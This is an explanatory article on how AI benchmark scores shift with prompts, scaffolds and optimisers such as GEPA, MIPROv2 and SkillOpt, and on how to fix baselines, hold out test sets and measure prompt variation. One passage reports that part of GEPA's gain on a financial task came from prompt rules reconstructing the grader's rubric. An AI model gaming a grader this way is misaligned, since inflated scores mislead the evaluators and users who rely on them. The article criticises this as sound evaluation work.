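# Measuring how much AI benchmark scores depend on prompt and policy optimisation

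## Three scores and the gaps between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading an AI system's attempts at them. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs to fix in real software, or prices to negotiate. The benchmark score is usually the average grade, often written as the percentage of tasks solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers and government institutes rely on them to compare models.

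A benchmark score depends on both the model and the prompt, which is the text the model responds to, although readers usually credit the score to the model alone. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompt into instructions, optional worked examples, and the query, which is the only part that changes from task to task. Whoever runs the benchmark writes the rest, and wording that works well for one model may work badly for another.

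Longer tasks need a scaffold (many papers call it a harness) as well as a prompt. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and control flow. To repair a bug, for example, a model has to open files, run code and check the results, all through the scaffold. The scaffold also determines what input the model receives at each step and when the attempt ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together.

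A policy is a rule that selects an agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. A model with a particular prompt and scaffold follows one policy, and changing any of these parts, or training the model further, can produce another. A policy can also be a rule that uses no language model. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models and some fixed rules at bargaining over a price. One rule, which gave up 10% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer, earned more than GPT-4o-mini, a small older model.

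One model can therefore get several scores on the same tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases from public leaderboards in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the spread among six leading models under the standard scaffold, which all scored within 4.9 points of each other.

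Other papers report mostly smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with each of three scaffolds and attributed 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on one set of hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for nine models, and a gap of 39.2 points for a Qwen model. The effect is therefore large for some pairings of model and scaffold and close to noise for others, so evaluators have to measure it to know its size.

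### The three scores

The baseline score is a model's score with a stated, unoptimised prompt and scaffold. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, began their mathematics tests from a one-line prompt that tells the model to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box. They chose such a simple prompt because, in a pilot with a carefully tuned one, neither of the two optimisers they were studying found anything better.

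The optimised score is the score on held-out tasks after a stated optimiser has used a stated budget. An optimiser is any procedure, automated or manual, that searches for a prompt, scaffold or policy that raises the score. The prompt it starts from is the seed prompt. Its budget, called the optimisation effort, may be measured in scored task attempts, tokens, training steps or hours of human work. The optimisers that Giummarra and colleagues ran included GEPA, in which a language model reviews records of earlier attempts and uses them to rewrite the prompt. After 445 scored attempts, GEPA's best prompt raised the score of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 competition mathematics problems.

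The full-information reference, or oracle, is the score of a policy that receives facts the agent under test cannot see. The evaluator must know these facts to calculate it. In the bargaining benchmark of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, the agent haggles with a simulated counterpart who has a secret limit price. Because the evaluator set that limit, the evaluator can also work out how well a bargainer who knew it would do. The oracle score shows how much there was to win, but there may be no policy that can win it all without the hidden facts.

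Many benchmarks have no comparable reference. The only hidden information in a mathematics problem is the answer, and a policy given the answer trivially scores 100%. Evaluators then use another reference, such as the maximum mark or the best score on record, and the reader needs to know which.

### Training, validation and held-out tasks

The optimised score is defined on held-out tasks because an optimiser can fit its prompt to the particular tasks it has seen. The usual remedy is to divide the benchmark into three sets with no task in common. The optimiser runs the model on the training set and uses the failures to write new candidate prompts. It then scores the candidates on the validation set and keeps the best. The held-out test set is used only after this prompt has been chosen, and the prompt's score on it is the one to report. Giummarra and colleagues split their mathematics problems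 into 150 for training, 100 for validation and 250 for the test.

The validation score is not good enough because the optimiser used those tasks to choose among prompts, even though it never wrote prompts from them. Every score on a finite set of tasks is partly luck, and the best of twenty candidates is likely to be a lucky one. The apparent gain from keeping the best of several noisy scores is selection noise. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' runs, the optimiser SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice placed in front of the task, raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on a set of reading questions from 0.620 to 0.776 on the tasks used for selection. On 500 held-out questions, the same edit lowered the score from 0.822 to 0.789.

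A test set is held out only if neither the optimiser nor the person choosing among its outputs has used it. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) kept the test questions of seven benchmarks from its optimisers. It then compared five prompting methods on those questions and reported each model's gain from the best method; the average gain was 6%. Choosing the best method by its test score uses the test set, so it was not fully held out. The resulting bias is probably small with only five methods, but a strict optimised score requires choosing the method before testing.

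The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of public bodies, counts tuning on the tasks used for the reported score among the most common and damaging mistakes in this work. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning (training and validation together), and 20 to 30% for the final score. It offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tasks is what matters. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the final score would rest on 20 to 30 tasks, so a single task would change it by three to five points.

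### Headroom and gap closed

Headroom is the distance from the baseline to a stated reference, and gap closed is the share of that distance that the optimiser covered:

headroom = reference score − baseline score

gap closed = (optimised score − baseline score) / (reference score − baseline score)

Suppose a model scores 60 with a plain prompt and 70 after optimisation, and a policy with full information scores 90. The headroom is the 30 points between the plain-prompt score and the full-information score, and optimisation gains 10 of them, or a third.

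The fraction depends heavily on the evaluator's starting point, so it does not measure the optimiser's success alone. The next table keeps the optimised score at 70 throughout.

| Baseline | Optimised | Reference | Headroom | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 40 | 70 | 90 | 50 | 60% |
| 68 | 70 | 90 | 22 | 9% |
| 60 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 25% |

With a careless prompt that scores 40, the same final result closes 60% of the gap. With a good prompt that scores 68, it closes 9%. In all three cases the finished system solves the same share of tasks and falls 20 points short of the reference. The formula can be rewritten to make the reason visible:

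gap closed = 1 − (reference − optimised) / (reference − baseline)

A weaker baseline enlarges the denominator of the last term while the numerator stays at 20, so the fraction of the gap closed rises towards 1 without any improvement in the result. In the bottom row, replacing the full-information policy's score with the maximum mark of 100 cuts the fraction from a third to a quarter. A percentage of gap closed means little unless all three scores are reported with it.

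The same thing happens with real data. Giummarra and colleagues used the maximum mark as their reference for the mathematics problems, so the rise from 85.2% to 90.8% closes about 38% of the gap. They also tested a prompt written by a person with ordinary care, which scored 87.2%. Starting from that score, the optimised prompt closes about 28% of the gap.

Gap closed is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the baseline is 88 and the reference is 90 on a test of 100 tasks, solving one more task closes half the gap. The fraction is negative when the optimised prompt scores below the seed, and it exceeds 100% when the optimised prompt scores above the reference, which means the reference was not a true ceiling.

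Giummarra and colleagues define headroom differently, as the distance from the baseline to the best score that any change of text could achieve with the model and the grading fixed. An engineer would most like to know that quantity, but no finite experiment reveals it. The definition here uses a reference that somebody has computed, so the measured headroom changes with the reference.

### Three questions about the same numbers

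People use scores like 60, 70 and 90 to judge how capable the model is, whether the benchmark still leaves room for improvement, and whether a published finding would hold after more optimisation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues criticise a similar confusion, in which readers treat one score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the whole agent, when only the last is well defined.

For capability, the optimised score is usually the better guide, because the baseline partly measures the prompt. This matters most to safety testers, since a weak prompt would lead them to underestimate a danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* concerns the search for a model's upper limit. That search involves more than prompts, as the institute also reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. But the baseline score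 of 60 is useful to someone who plans to give the model one plain line of instruction. NAAIMES therefore bases the choice on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should hold the prompt constant if they want to know how well it works, and look for one that suits the model if they want to know what the model can do.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, or when it leaves them no room to improve. In the invented case, the optimised score is 20 points below the reference, which suggests room to improve, provided that an agent without the hidden facts could gain some of those points. Unoptimised scores can also mislead about saturation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Aali and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 Mini 0.6 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the standard prompt and 4.3 points ahead when each model had its best prompt. Each score has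 a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so this example is only suggestive.

A finding survives more optimisation if it still holds after someone has worked harder on the prompts. The most common finding is a ranking, and Aali and colleagues give a clear example of one that did not survive. It comes from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical values from patient notes. With the standard prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%, a lead far outside the margin of error. With the best prompt for each model, the scores were 34.7% and 35.3%, so the 13-point lead had come from a standard prompt that suited o3 Mini but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

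Sadjoli and colleagues compared rankings of five models on eight datasets before and after an optimiser rewrote the instructions for each model. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal, averaged 0.23. This means that roughly four of the ten pairs of models changed order. The models date from 2024. The researchers ran each optimisation once, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

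Prompt optimisation does not always raise the scores of newer models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles across eight models, and none of its six optimisers raised the mean score of GPT-5.6. Two of them returned the original prompt. GPT-5.6 may still have had headroom on those puzzles, because a failed search shows only that a particular optimiser, with a particular seed and budget, found no improvement. By contrast, one prompt that scores 70 on held-out tasks is enough to show that a model can reach about 70, however many other prompts failed.

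In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) report that, on a financial-analysis task with gpt-6, the optimiser ESPO produced no gain, while GEPA raised the score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who had run only ESPO might well have concluded that the prompt could not be improved. However, some of GEPA's gain had little to do with finance, as Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of it to rules in the new prompt that reconstructed the grader's scoring rubric.

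## Fixing the baseline and measuring ordinary prompt variation

Evaluators should fix the baseline before they optimise anything, because choosing it afterwards would let them inflate the gain by picking a worse prompt. They should also measure how much the score varies between ordinary, unoptimised prompts. A three-point gain from optimisation means little if a few casual rewordings change the score by five points.

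### What to record

A usable record of a baseline includes the decoding settings, the reasoning mode and the answer parser as well as the prompt, because changing any of them can change the score. Decoding settings control how the model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. The answer parser is the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text for the grader to compare with the correct one.

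| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text as sent, with any worked examples, separators and line breaks |
| Model | The provider's exact identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and the dates of the test |
| Decoding | Temperature, output limit, random seed and number of runs per task |
| Reasoning | Whether the mode was on, and the effort level or token budget |
| Tools and scaffold | Every tool, the scaffold's version, and limits on steps and time |
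| Answer parser | The code or judge prompt, and how it treats answers it cannot read |
| Tasks | Which tasks the score covers, and which the evaluator kept for the final test |

Using the benchmark's published prompt as the baseline makes the score comparable with other people's. For judging an optimiser, the fairest baseline is usually a prompt written with ordinary care, because a developer could write one in a few minutes. An evaluator can also report the gain over two baselines, as is possible with the mathematics tests by Giummarra and colleagues.

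Few papers give enough detail to reconstruct their baseline. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Of the full texts, 71.9% described the prompting strategy and 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% mentioned whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% mentioned whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. That rate is rising, but was only 3% among papers from 2026.

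The share of papers with prompts a reader could reuse is lower than 71.9%, because a paper can describe its strategy without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit which found that 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt. Their own figures are approximate, because a single language model read all the papers and the available full texts lean towards medicine and education. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers most of the table above but not the answer parser.

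### How a weak baseline creates headroom

The study by Aali and colleagues, which supplied the MedCalc-Bench reversal, is the clearest demonstration of what a plain baseline does. It began from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking framework with public leaderboards, and took HELM's commonly reported prompt, which gives no worked examples and does not ask for reasoning. The researchers compared it with four alternatives built in DSPy, a framework that assembles prompts from parts:

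- Zero-Shot Predict keeps HELM's instruction and puts it in DSPy's layout.
- Zero-Shot CoT also asks for chain-of-thought, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- BFRS is an optimiser that adds up to three worked examples to the chain-of-thought prompt.
- MIPROv2 is an optimiser that chooses worked examples and rewrites the instruction as well.

They ran all five on six models and seven benchmarks. Three are general: MMLU-Pro (exam questions that need reasoning), GPQA and GSM8K (school mathematics). The other four are medical: MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, and the gain from its best method, in percentage points.

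| Model | HELM baseline | Zero-Shot Predict | Zero-Shot CoT | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
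| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The gains in the last column average about 6 points, which is the study's headline figure of 6%. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in DSPy's layout, 66.2% with chain-of-thought and 66.3% with the two optimisers. The optimisers gained 5.8 points over HELM's prompt, closing 15% of the gap to a perfect score, but only 0.1 points over the chain-of-thought prompt, closing 0.3% of the remaining gap. Almost all of their apparent gain was possible because the baseline prompt did not include an instruction to reason.

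A further test on MedCalc-Bench supports this reading. The researchers removed the chain-of-thought from the optimisers' prompts and kept everything else the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without chain-of-thought and 21.7% with it, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% and 26.8%. The chain-of-thought prompt was only 164 tokens longer than HELM's, whereas the optimisers' worked examples added more than 1,700 tokens to every question.

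When each model used its best prompting method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so either lead could be chance. The change on GSM8K is less likely to be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% with the best prompts. The margins of error there are about two points.

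Picking each model's best method by its test score inflated the average gain only slightly, to 6.1 points from the 5.7 that chain-of-thought, chosen in advance, would have given. The reversals also hold when every model gets the chain-of-thought prompt. Claude leads o3 Mini by 79.7% to 76.2% on MMLU-Pro and by 35.3% to 34.2% on MedCalc-Bench, and GPT-4o leads Gemini by 90.7% to 83.1% on GSM8K.

The near-tie between chain-of-thought and the optimisers is weaker evidence because the searches were short. BFRS ran 16 trials and MIPROv2 ran 13. Each search was run only once, so the margins of error don't include variation between searches. On MMLU-Pro the optimisers had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation, and MIPROv2 lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. Other results in the same study show gains beyond chain-of-thought. With the optimiser GEPA, GPT-4o scored 73.2% on MMLU-Pro,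 two points above the best of the five methods. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought and 78.8% with MIPROv2. A longer search might well have separated the optimisers from chain-of-thought on the main benchmarks too.

The six models date from May 2024 to August 2025. Only o3 Mini is a reasoning model, and it gained least, presumably because it already reasons without being asked. Leading models now usually reason before answering, so leaving out a request for chain-of-thought probably lowers their scores less than it lowered GPT-4o's. An evaluator can still recreate the old weak baseline by switching reasoning off, and most of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited don't include enough detail for a reader to tell whether this happened.

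### How much ordinary wording matters

In Aali and colleagues' study, switching to DSPy's layout alone changed the average score by less than a point, but some individual scores changed much more. With the instruction unchanged, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8% on GPQA, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K. Researchers had documented such effects in earlier models.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitalisation, colons, spaces, line breaks and option numbering in prompts without changing their meaning. They measured the spread between the scores with the best and worst formats. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of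 6.4 points over 320 formats. Formats also changed which model scored higher. When one format put either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B at least two points ahead of the other, a different format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the task instructions. For most tasks they had GPT-3.5 write around 200 paraphrases, which they checked by hand. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million answers. In tasks that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model in the same family, by 46. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

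They concluded that the right summary depends on how the score will be used. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product cares about a model's best score over the paraphrases, and should confirm it on new tasks. For a general comparison of models, they recommend the average. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best paraphrase and 0.17 on average.

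These were small or early models, and small models can still be this unstable. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. The choice of prompt could put any of the six first, including those that came last with the default prompt.

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the grading. If a model replies "the second option" and the parser looks for the letter B, a correct answer counts as wrong, and changing the prompt format can change how often this happens. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared conventional grading with grading by a second language model, which judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science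 questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with conventional grading and 0.005 with the judge. For the four open models, the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order.

The conventional method on ARC-Challenge compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without using its written reply. Sclar and colleagues graded most of their results in a similar way, so their large spreads may partly reflect the grading. A judge model is not always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a parser that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

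Wording still affected individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either always right or always wrong across the templates on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA. Most of the differences between templates cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions, but they cancel less reliably on a test of 30.

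In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on deliberately altered questions. For each kind of change, they took the alteration that lowered scores most on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, then averaged the drops. Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. For the six open models, paraphrasing lowered scores by about a point or less, which fits Hua and colleagues' finding that rewording matters little under good grading. Evaluators can usually keep typos out of a benchmark, so the paraphrasing figures are more relevant to choosing a baseline.

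Romanou and colleagues also propose a way to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. They mark each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The last term comes from questions that a model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others. Its share of the total variance is the model's brittleness. Suppose a model always answers two of four questions correctly, always fails the third, and gets the fourth right with half the prompts. The variance within the fourth question is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and within the others it is zero, so the average across the four questions is 0.0625. The model is right 62.5% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Brittleness is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

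Brittleness reached about half for some models. Wording accounts for at most that much, because the researchers ran each prompt only once, and a model with any randomness can change its answer when the same prompt is rerun.

### Estimating the whole distribution

The spread between the best and worst prompts' scores is a flawed summary because it tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts. Quantiles do not have this problem. The median is the score that half the prompts reach, and the 95th percentile is the score that only one prompt in twenty exceeds. Estimating quantiles can take many model calls, however, since scoring 100 prompts in full takes 100 times as many calls as scoring one.

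PromptEval, a method from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cuts this to about the cost of two ordinary runs. Picture a grid with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question, where every cell holds a 1 or a 0. The method fills in a small part of the grid and predicts the rest:

1. Choose cells at random, keeping the number of tries per template and per question roughly equal.
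2. Run the model on those cells and grade the answers.
3. Fit a model that gives each template i a strength θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, with the probability of a correct answer equal to 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
4. Estimate each template's score from its observed and predicted answers.
5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

The formula in the third step is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different questions. A template of strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The fourth step weights the two kinds of answer by how many questions the template has tried:

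estimated score = λ × observed average + (1 − λ) × predicted average

Here λ is the share of questions tried. MMLU, an exam benchmark in 57 subjects, has about 250 questions per subject, so 100 templates make a grid of 25,000 cells for each subject. The number of evaluations in two ordinary runs covers 500 cells, or five questions per template. Five answers alone reveal very little about a template, but they become useful because the fitted model estimates how hard each question is from the other templates' results. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results for one template contribute to the estimates for similar ones.

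Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks where they had the full grid to check the estimates against. The median was accurate after 200 answers, around 1% of the grid, but the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more. Polo and colleagues interpret the 5th percentile as the score a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95th as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve. An optimiser can exceed the 95th percentile because it writes prompts outside the pool.

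The simple formula gives each template the same strength on every question. It would describe a template poorly if that template helped with arithmetic but hurt with reading, which is a reason to fit the formula to each kind of task separately. The method was tested on short questions with open models from 2024 and earlier, so evaluators of long agent tasks would need to check that it works there.

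In the full MMLU grid, which covered 15 open models, the best and worst of the 100 templates were typically about 10 points apart within a single subject. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Measuring ordinary prompt variation is therefore more important for a narrow benchmark than for a broad one.

Polo and colleagues don't settle which prompts count as ordinary, so evaluators still have to decide. Machine-written paraphrases are a practical choice. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 84 to 90% of theirs were valid, and that removing the invalid ones hardly changed the model rankings.

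Scores differ between prompts partly because of noise that would also appear if the evaluator reran a single prompt. *ReJump* (2025), a paper on the structure of models' reasoning, divides the standard deviation across prompts by the standard deviation across reruns of the default prompt. A ratio near 1 means that rewording the prompt changes the score about as much as rerunning it. The paper used three prompts and three reruns, which is too few for a firm conclusion. If wording had no effect and scores were normally distributed, the ratio would fall between 0.16 and 6.2 in 95% of such experiments. With twenty prompts and twenty reruns, the range would be about 0.6 to 1.6.

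The distribution shows how much of an optimiser's gain ordinary rewording could produce. The model in the earlier example scores 60 with its baseline prompt and 70 after optimisation. If 100 ordinary prompts have a median of 60 and a 95th percentile of 67, the baseline is typical and the optimised prompt reaches a score that ordinary rewording rarely does. If the median is 66, the baseline was an unlucky choice, and a typical ordinary prompt would have gained six of the ten points without optimisation. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should score the ordinary prompts on the same held-out tasks as the optimised one. This does not spoil the test set, provided that nobody uses those scores to choose a prompt.

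## Running a prompt or policy optimiser

Once the evaluator has fixed the baseline and measured ordinary variation, they can run an optimiser. Bootstrapped few-shot search, MIPROv2, GEPA and SkillOpt all generate and score candidate prompts without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They differ in how they generate candidates and choose among them.

### Searching over examples and instructions

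A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples. Bootstrapped few-shot search with random search, the BFRS optimiser in Aali and colleagues' study, finds these examples automatically:

1. Run the model on the training tasks with the seed prompt.
2. Keep the attempts that the grader marks correct, including the model's reasoning and any intermediate steps.
3. Draw several random sets of these attempts and put each set into a copy of the prompt.
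4. Score each copy on the validation set and keep the best.

The model generates its own examples, so nobody has to write out the reasoning by hand. But the search has few examples to choose from if the seed prompt almost never succeeds, and it never changes the instruction.

MIPROv2 searches over instructions as well as examples. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes the original version, MIPRO. MIPROv2 bootstraps several sets of examples in the same way, has a language model write several candidate instructions, and then looks for the best pairing of instruction and example set. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, a common setting, there are 324 combinations for a single prompt. A system with two prompts has more than 100,000, which is far too many to score.

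MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the scores so far which combination is worth trying next. Its method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into a better group and a worse group and compares how often each option appears in them:

preference for an option = its share of the better group / its share of the worse group

If instruction 7 appears in 3 of the 10 best trials and 2 of the other 40, the ratio is 30% / 5% = 6, and the search will try that instruction more often. The full calculation smooths the shares so that the search can still pick rarely tried options. MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before this search begins, so it can identify a bad instruction but does not use the failures to write a better one.

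### Rewriting prompts from their failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, does use the failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a bare score discards most of what an attempt reveals, since the transcript often shows where the model went wrong. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the seed prompt, which it scores on every validation task. It then repeats these steps:

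1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the parent on a few training tasks (three in the paper) and record the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the grader.
3. Show these records to a language model and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if its score is no higher than the parent's.
5. Otherwise, score the new prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

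When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

One of the paper's benchmarks, PUPA, shows what an iteration does. A trusted model must rewrite a user's private request for a stronger external model without revealing personal details. The score combines the quality of the final answer with a penalty for leaked information. The seed prompt, a two-sentence instruction to write a privacy-preserving request, scored 82.3 on the validation tasks.

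Suppose GEPA draws three training requests, and the rewritten versions still contain a name, a date and a web link. The feedback lists quality and leakage separately, so the language model in step 3 can identify leakage as the problem. In the real run, an early revised prompt, which scored 91.0, instructed the model to replace names, places, dates and links with general terms while keeping the request clear enough to answer. A later prompt, which scored 94.4, added advice for particular kinds of request, such as stating that a character profile is fictional.

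The choice of parent in step 1 is GEPA's other distinctive feature. An obvious rule is to choose the prompt with the best average every time, but the search can then get stuck refining one approach. GEPA instead looks for the best prompt on each validation task. Here is an invented pool of four prompts and four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
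| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Prompt B is best on two tasks, and A and C on one each. GEPA picks its parent at random in those proportions, so B has a 50% chance and A and C have 25% each. D is not best on any task, so it has no chance, even though its average equals A's. GEPA also drops any prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier. A's success on task 1 may come from a rule that B lacks, and keeping A preserves that rule for later prompts to build on.

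On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and choosing among the four best prompts raised it by 5.1. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the held-out average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7 with about the same number of attempts.

GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation. PUPA has 111 validation tasks, so a prompt that passes step 4 takes 3 + 3 + 111 = 117 attempts, while one that fails takes six. The run with Qwen3 8B used 2,426 attempts, enough to add at most 19 prompts to the pool.

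### Small edits to a skill document

GEPA may rewrite the whole prompt at once, and a rewrite that fixes one failure can delete a rule that prevented others. SkillOpt limits the size of each change. It works on a skill, a document of procedures and advice that the scaffold puts in front of the model at the start of each task. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe each step as follows:

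1. Run the agent with the current skill on a batch of training tasks.
2. Have a second language model study the failures and successes in small groups and propose additions, deletions and replacements.
3. Merge the proposals, rank them, and apply only the top few.
4. Score the edited skill on the validation set, and accept it only if it beats the current one.
5. If it fails, record the edits and the drop in score, so that later proposals can avoid the same mistake.

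The limit in step 3 acts like the learning rate in ordinary training, which controls how far each update moves the model. By default, the limit starts high and shrinks. After each pass through the training data, SkillOpt also compares the old and new skills on the same tasks and writes longer-term advice, which must pass the same validation gate. The finished skills are 300 to 2,000 tokens long and result from only one to four accepted edits.

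With GPT-5.5 in a plain chat setting, SkillOpt raised the average score over six benchmarks from 58.8 with no skill to 82.3. A skill written by a person scored 73.7, so 14.9 of the 23.5 points gained were available without an optimiser. SkillOpt's advantage over the human-written skill varied widely between benchmarks. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the scores were 41.8 with no skill, 72.9 with the human-written skill and 80.7 with SkillOpt. On a set of research-level mathematics questions, they were 37.6, 38.4 and 66.9.

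Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt in 52 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold, and it was best or tied for best in all of them. But when Giummarra and colleagues tested it with two models on a set of reading questions, it lowered both models' held-out scores. The gain a skill optimiser reports when it finishes is a validation figure. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) defines this figure as the sum of the accepted improvements on the tasks the gate uses.

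### Optimising more than the prompt

With the model and scaffold fixed, each prompt produces one policy. Letting the optimiser change the scaffold as well adds more policies without removing any, and training the weights adds more again. The best score that exists can therefore only rise or stay the same:

best over prompts ≤ best over prompts and scaffolds ≤ best over prompts, scaffolds and weights

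An optimiser may still find a worse policy in the larger set, because it has more to search with the same budget.

Optimising the tool descriptions is the smallest step beyond optimising the main prompt. These descriptions tell the model what each tool does and when to use it. Since they are text, an optimiser can edit them like any other prompt. Better descriptions can lead the model to properly use tools it had ignored or misused, but they cannot add a tool that the scaffold lacks.

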